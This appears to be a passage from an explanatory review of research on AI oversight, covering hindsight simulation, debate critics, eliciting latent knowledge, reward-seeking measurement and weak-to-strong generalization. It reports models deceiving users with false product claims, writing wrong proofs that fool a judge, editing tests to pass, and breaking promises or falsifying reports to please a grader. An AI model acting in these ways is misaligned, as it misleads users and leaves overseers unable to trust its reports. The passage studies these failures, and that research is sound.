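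When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase, both measures rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, then chose whether to return the purchase.

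| Chatbot trained on | Rating before finding out | Rating after finding out | True utility | Buyers who returned the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots (first column) were about equal, so they gave little indication that one had been steering customers towards products that most buyers returned.

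Hindsight helps here even if the simulation is imperfect. The simulated television has whatever resolution the simulator gives it, regardless of what the chatbot promised, so an exaggerated promise no longer earns a better rating. Farquhar and colleagues warned that an agent graded in a simulator can learn any hack that works there. A shopping chatbot has few ways to exploit this simulator, because its words affect the result mainly through which product the customer picks.

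The overseer still cannot see some outcomes. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't mark down a chatbot for talking them out of a suitable product. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may miss long-term consequences.

### When the overseer sees and misjudges

Hindsight worked because the customers knew what they wanted and would have graded correctly if they had seen the television. An overseer with a false belief sees the relevant facts but misjudges them, so showing her more of what the agent did doesn't help.

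The CUDA example illustrates both problems. Suppose one overseer can't see suppressed errors and thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, while another reads every error message but is 80% sure that the CUDA message is a harmless warning and that CUDA works.

| Overseer's problem | True return of a failed installation | Inferred from her usual log | Inferred from a complete log |
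| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind spot | −5 (error hidden) | −2 | −5 |
| False belief | −4 (error shown) | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−4) = 8 | 8 |

A complete log corrects the first overseer's grade but doesn't change the second's. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the second overseer values an attempt at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.3 and stopping at 1, so her agent learns to make attempts that will probably fail, and it has no need to hide them. To correct her grade, she would have to learn what the message means, for instance by running a program that needs CUDA. Similarly, a doctor who wrongly thinks a drug ruins the kidneys won't change her mind after reading more of one patient's chart, but a good study of the drug might persuade her.

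Wen's evaluators probably had both problems. Three minutes was too short to read a long passage closely, and some of them accepted made-up statistics because they sounded authoritative. The researchers didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes more time would have prevented.

An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to isolating misjudgment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read the problem and the whole written solution, then decided whether the final answer was right. It didn't see the model's private reasoning, but a good enough mathematician could have judged the answer without it. The judge could solve only about 67% of such problems itself. As training went on, the reward kept rising while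 the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

The researchers then had the model that wrote the solutions also act as a critic. The critic argued against each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected that solution. It had no extra facts about the problem, but it could point out a mistake that the judge had missed.

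| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answer checking | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and an exact answer key. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held up for many more training steps after its peak instead of falling. An overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she doesn't know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner, but a second round of argument, in which the model replied to the critic, made up for this.

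In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The critic used the extra text to exploit one of the judge's false beliefs instead of correcting another. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake.

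## Whether the agent adopts the overseer's procedure or predicts the overseer

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could earn its reward by finding real mistakes or by writing at a length the judge liked. An overseer who looks only at the grades can't tell which of these her agent has learned. The same problem arises with whole decision procedures, because three quite different agents can earn identical grades:

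- An adopter has taken on the overseer's way of deciding.
- A lookalike decides in some other way that leads to the same choices in training.
- A reward-seeker works out what the grader will reward and does that.

Suppose an overseer who believes in EDT trains all three on Newcomb's problem with the 90% predictor, and also lets them take the transparent box alone. She sees only their choices. She awards 900,000 for the opaque box, 101,000 for both boxes and 1,000 for the transparent box, so all three learn to take the opaque box alone.

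Then the predictor breaks down and starts filling the opaque box at random, with the odds of a coin toss. A new overseer who hates gambling also takes over and rewards only sure gains. The agents know about both changes.

| Agent | Reasoning | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopter | The choice is no longer evidence about the box, so both boxes are worth $501,000 and the opaque box $500,000 | Both boxes |
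| Lookalike | It has a habit of taking the opaque box | Opaque box alone |
| Reward-seeker | The new overseer rewards a sure $1,000 | Transparent box alone |

Oesterheld's proof assumes that the agent cares only about reward. So a CDT agent that takes one box to earn reward from an EDT overseer hasn't adopted EDT.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training on human judgments could produce a model of the human judge. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

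The natural remedy is to ask. Developers could add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions using its internal picture of the vault, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answers. They would hope that it also answers honestly in complicated cases. But two reporters fit this training:

- The direct translator looks up where the AI's internal picture places the diamond and puts that into human terms.
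- The human simulator takes the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an old picture, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

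Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a perfect translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches them all. If people make no mistakes, both match every label, so the labels can't determine which one training finds. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training would find the translator, since the AI has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so the simulator is a problem for them as long as they can't rule it out.

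The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one proposed fix, which is to reward a reporter when its answers are hard to predict or when they change with the AI's internal state. A simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and answer as if that situation were real.

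Another approach is to stop using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this on a task where models are better than people, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. People were right 60% of the time. The paper reports 80% accuracy for a method without human labels, which is as good as using the correct labels and better than prompting the model with the human labels.

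But such methods can track something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning. No grader had rewarded the model for agreeing with the character, so an answer that agrees with someone is weak evidence that the model is tracking a grader.

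### Whether reward becomes the goal

The human simulator is a worry about what a model reports. A similar worry about its goals is that an agent trained on reward will come to pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this does not happen by default. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing trash and cans at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. It has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has had no such motive to strengthen. A clever robot might later understand what the button does and still not press it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

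According to the essay, training selects the agents that get the most reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't mainly want that.

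The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but its author withdrew this claim in November 2022 as "not true in general". The essay now says only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Training can also strengthen the thoughts that came before the reward, as the perfect-labels experiment suggests, but we can't assume it always does.

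The author also concedes a point that matters for language models. If an agent trains on many different tasks, each task strengthens its own narrow habits, but all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward. The essay doesn't analyze agents that begin as language models. These agents have trained on a lot of text about graders and tests before their first reward, so they can start with the thoughts that the robot lacked.

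Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sets out a more general account, the behavioral selection model. It asks how far each possible motivation leads to actions that help that motivation keep its influence over the AI after training. Three families of motivation do about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, such as being deployed.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and earn reward in order to get it.
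- "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives that together lead to high-reward behavior.

Reward can't distinguish a kludge, which is a kind of lookalike, from a fitness-seeker or a schemer, so which one training produces depends on other factors. A simple goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow one, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to keep track of when reward no longer serves its real aim. If that never happens in training, this extra reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

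An agent that wants what its developers want can at best tie with these, and only if the grades are accurate. If one of a program's tests is wrong, an agent that insists on writing a correct program fails that test, while a reward-seeker passes them all. As with the mislabeled diamonds, the grader's mistakes favor the agent that predicts the grader.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so a developer who reads what the model writes before it acts can miss reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behavior changed.

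They first had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. In another set, the preferences are the other way around. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure is

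(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behavior to copy.

The opposing preference is necessary because, in early trials without it, a model that had learned what one party liked often assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must support the law. Stating the preferences in the prompt didn't work well either, because models suspected a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

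The main subjects were four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the early one did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the strength of the checkpoints' preference for one over the other changed much less.

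The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task finished. The table also includes two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests.

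| Model | What the researchers measured | Gap towards the grader before further training | Gap afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, early and late checkpoints | Broken promises | 16 points (40% against 24%) | 78 points (87% against 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat | Use of comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat | Use of comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

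Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by about 68. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The late checkpoint nearly fits this definition. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted results, it nearly always kept its promise at the expense of the task. At least for programming tasks after a long and varied training run, this is evidence against the essay's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. The essay's logical point still holds, since the unmodified Kimi K2.5 hardly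 favored the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its role less well than the others.

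The rise over o3's training is more convincing than the size of any single gap. More persuasive documents about the grader could produce a gap, but they wouldn't by themselves explain the rise, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. Later checkpoints might recall the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and European law would show no gap however good its recall. The researchers considered this explanation and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

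The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The rise was weaker or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor set-up. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

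### Whether a stronger agent copies a weaker overseer's mistakes

A human simulator would reproduce its overseer's mistakes, so one can look for it by training a capable model on the labels of a weaker one. OpenAI researchers did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They measured the share of the performance gap that the stronger model, the student, recovered:

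(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the supervisor's labels 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

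On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most worrying for overseers because developers use such predictions to grade chatbots.

The students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples, as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Yet larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the labels disagreed, raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when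 the difference in size between student and supervisor was largest.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of which errors pass to the student. Split the supervisor's error *e* into a part *Pe*, made up of patterns the student can represent, and a remainder *Qe*. For the simplest kind of student they study, the average squared errors are:

- Supervisor: ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²
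- Student: *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

Here *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of *Pe* and filters out *Qe*, so its error is lower than its supervisor's whenever ‖*Qe*‖² is larger than *A*. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. With a single supervisor, this happens if *A* is 2 and the student can represent 1 unit of the supervisor's error in the first case and 4 in the second.

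By this account, a student learns a doctor's consistent false belief more easily than her careless mistakes. If she mislabels one patient in ten at random, her errors have no pattern to learn, but if she always marks down a drug because she thinks it ruins the kidneys, the student learns that simple pattern. Consulting several doctors may not reveal the false belief. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors carry no information about an error they all share. Detecting a shared error requires some correct labels.

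This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, since a larger model can represent more patterns. The 2023 researchers suggested that another model's errors may be hard to fit with limited training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including stopping training early. If these are right, much longer training on the same overseer's labels could remove the advantage. Li and Cai's theory also covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

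Better training methods can reduce the copying. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic search for such methods, using small Qwen models as supervisor and student. On a chat preference task, two of the researchers recovered 23% of the gap after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the agents recovered 97% within five days. Several of the agents' methods compared the weak labels with the student's own predictions and gave less weight to labels that seemed doubtful.

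The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. That score depends on the correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman model would lack. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

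### What would count as adoption

An adopter keeps using the overseer's procedure when the grader is absent, changes her views or is known to be wrong. None of these tests is enough on its own to identify an adopter. Suppose the senior doctor weighs a drug's benefits against kidney damage, and wrongly believes that vasopressin causes it. She has trained three assistants that all advise against vasopressin.

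| Situation | Adopter | Lookalike with a habit of advising against vasopressin | Reward-seeker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody will grade the advice | Against | Against | Unclear |
| The doctor announces that she no longer cares about kidneys | Against | Against | In favor |
| The assistant has read a study showing that the drug is safe for the kidneys, but the doctor hasn't | In favor | Against | Against |

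The adopter changes its advice after reading the study because it took on the doctor's way of weighing harms and benefits, which it can use without keeping her false belief. The doctor would have changed her advice too if she had read the study. An assistant that kept advising against the drug might be copying her mistake or trying to please her. We could tell which by seeing whether its advice changed when she changed her mind about kidneys.

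Testing how an agent behaves without a grader is hard because the agent has to believe that nobody is grading. *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a reward-seeker might behave after training as though it were still in training. It suggests "honest tests", in which developers actually give a model control of its own reward in an isolated setting. In theory, a reward-seeker would set the reward to its maximum. But it might not trust the offer, and a model that mainly wanted developers to deploy it would have reason to behave well.

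Current evidence covers only parts of the table. Kimi K2.6's stated views on decision theory changed on questions that nobody had graded, but the researchers didn't vary what it believed about its graders. Højmark and colleagues varied those beliefs, and the late o3 checkpoint largely followed the grader. They didn't test whether it would follow a grader it knew to be mistaken about the facts.

An overseer may not always want an agent that adopts her decision procedure. If she were persuaded to take one box instead of two, an agent that had adopted CDT from her would keep taking both, while Christiano's approval-directed agent would follow her new view.
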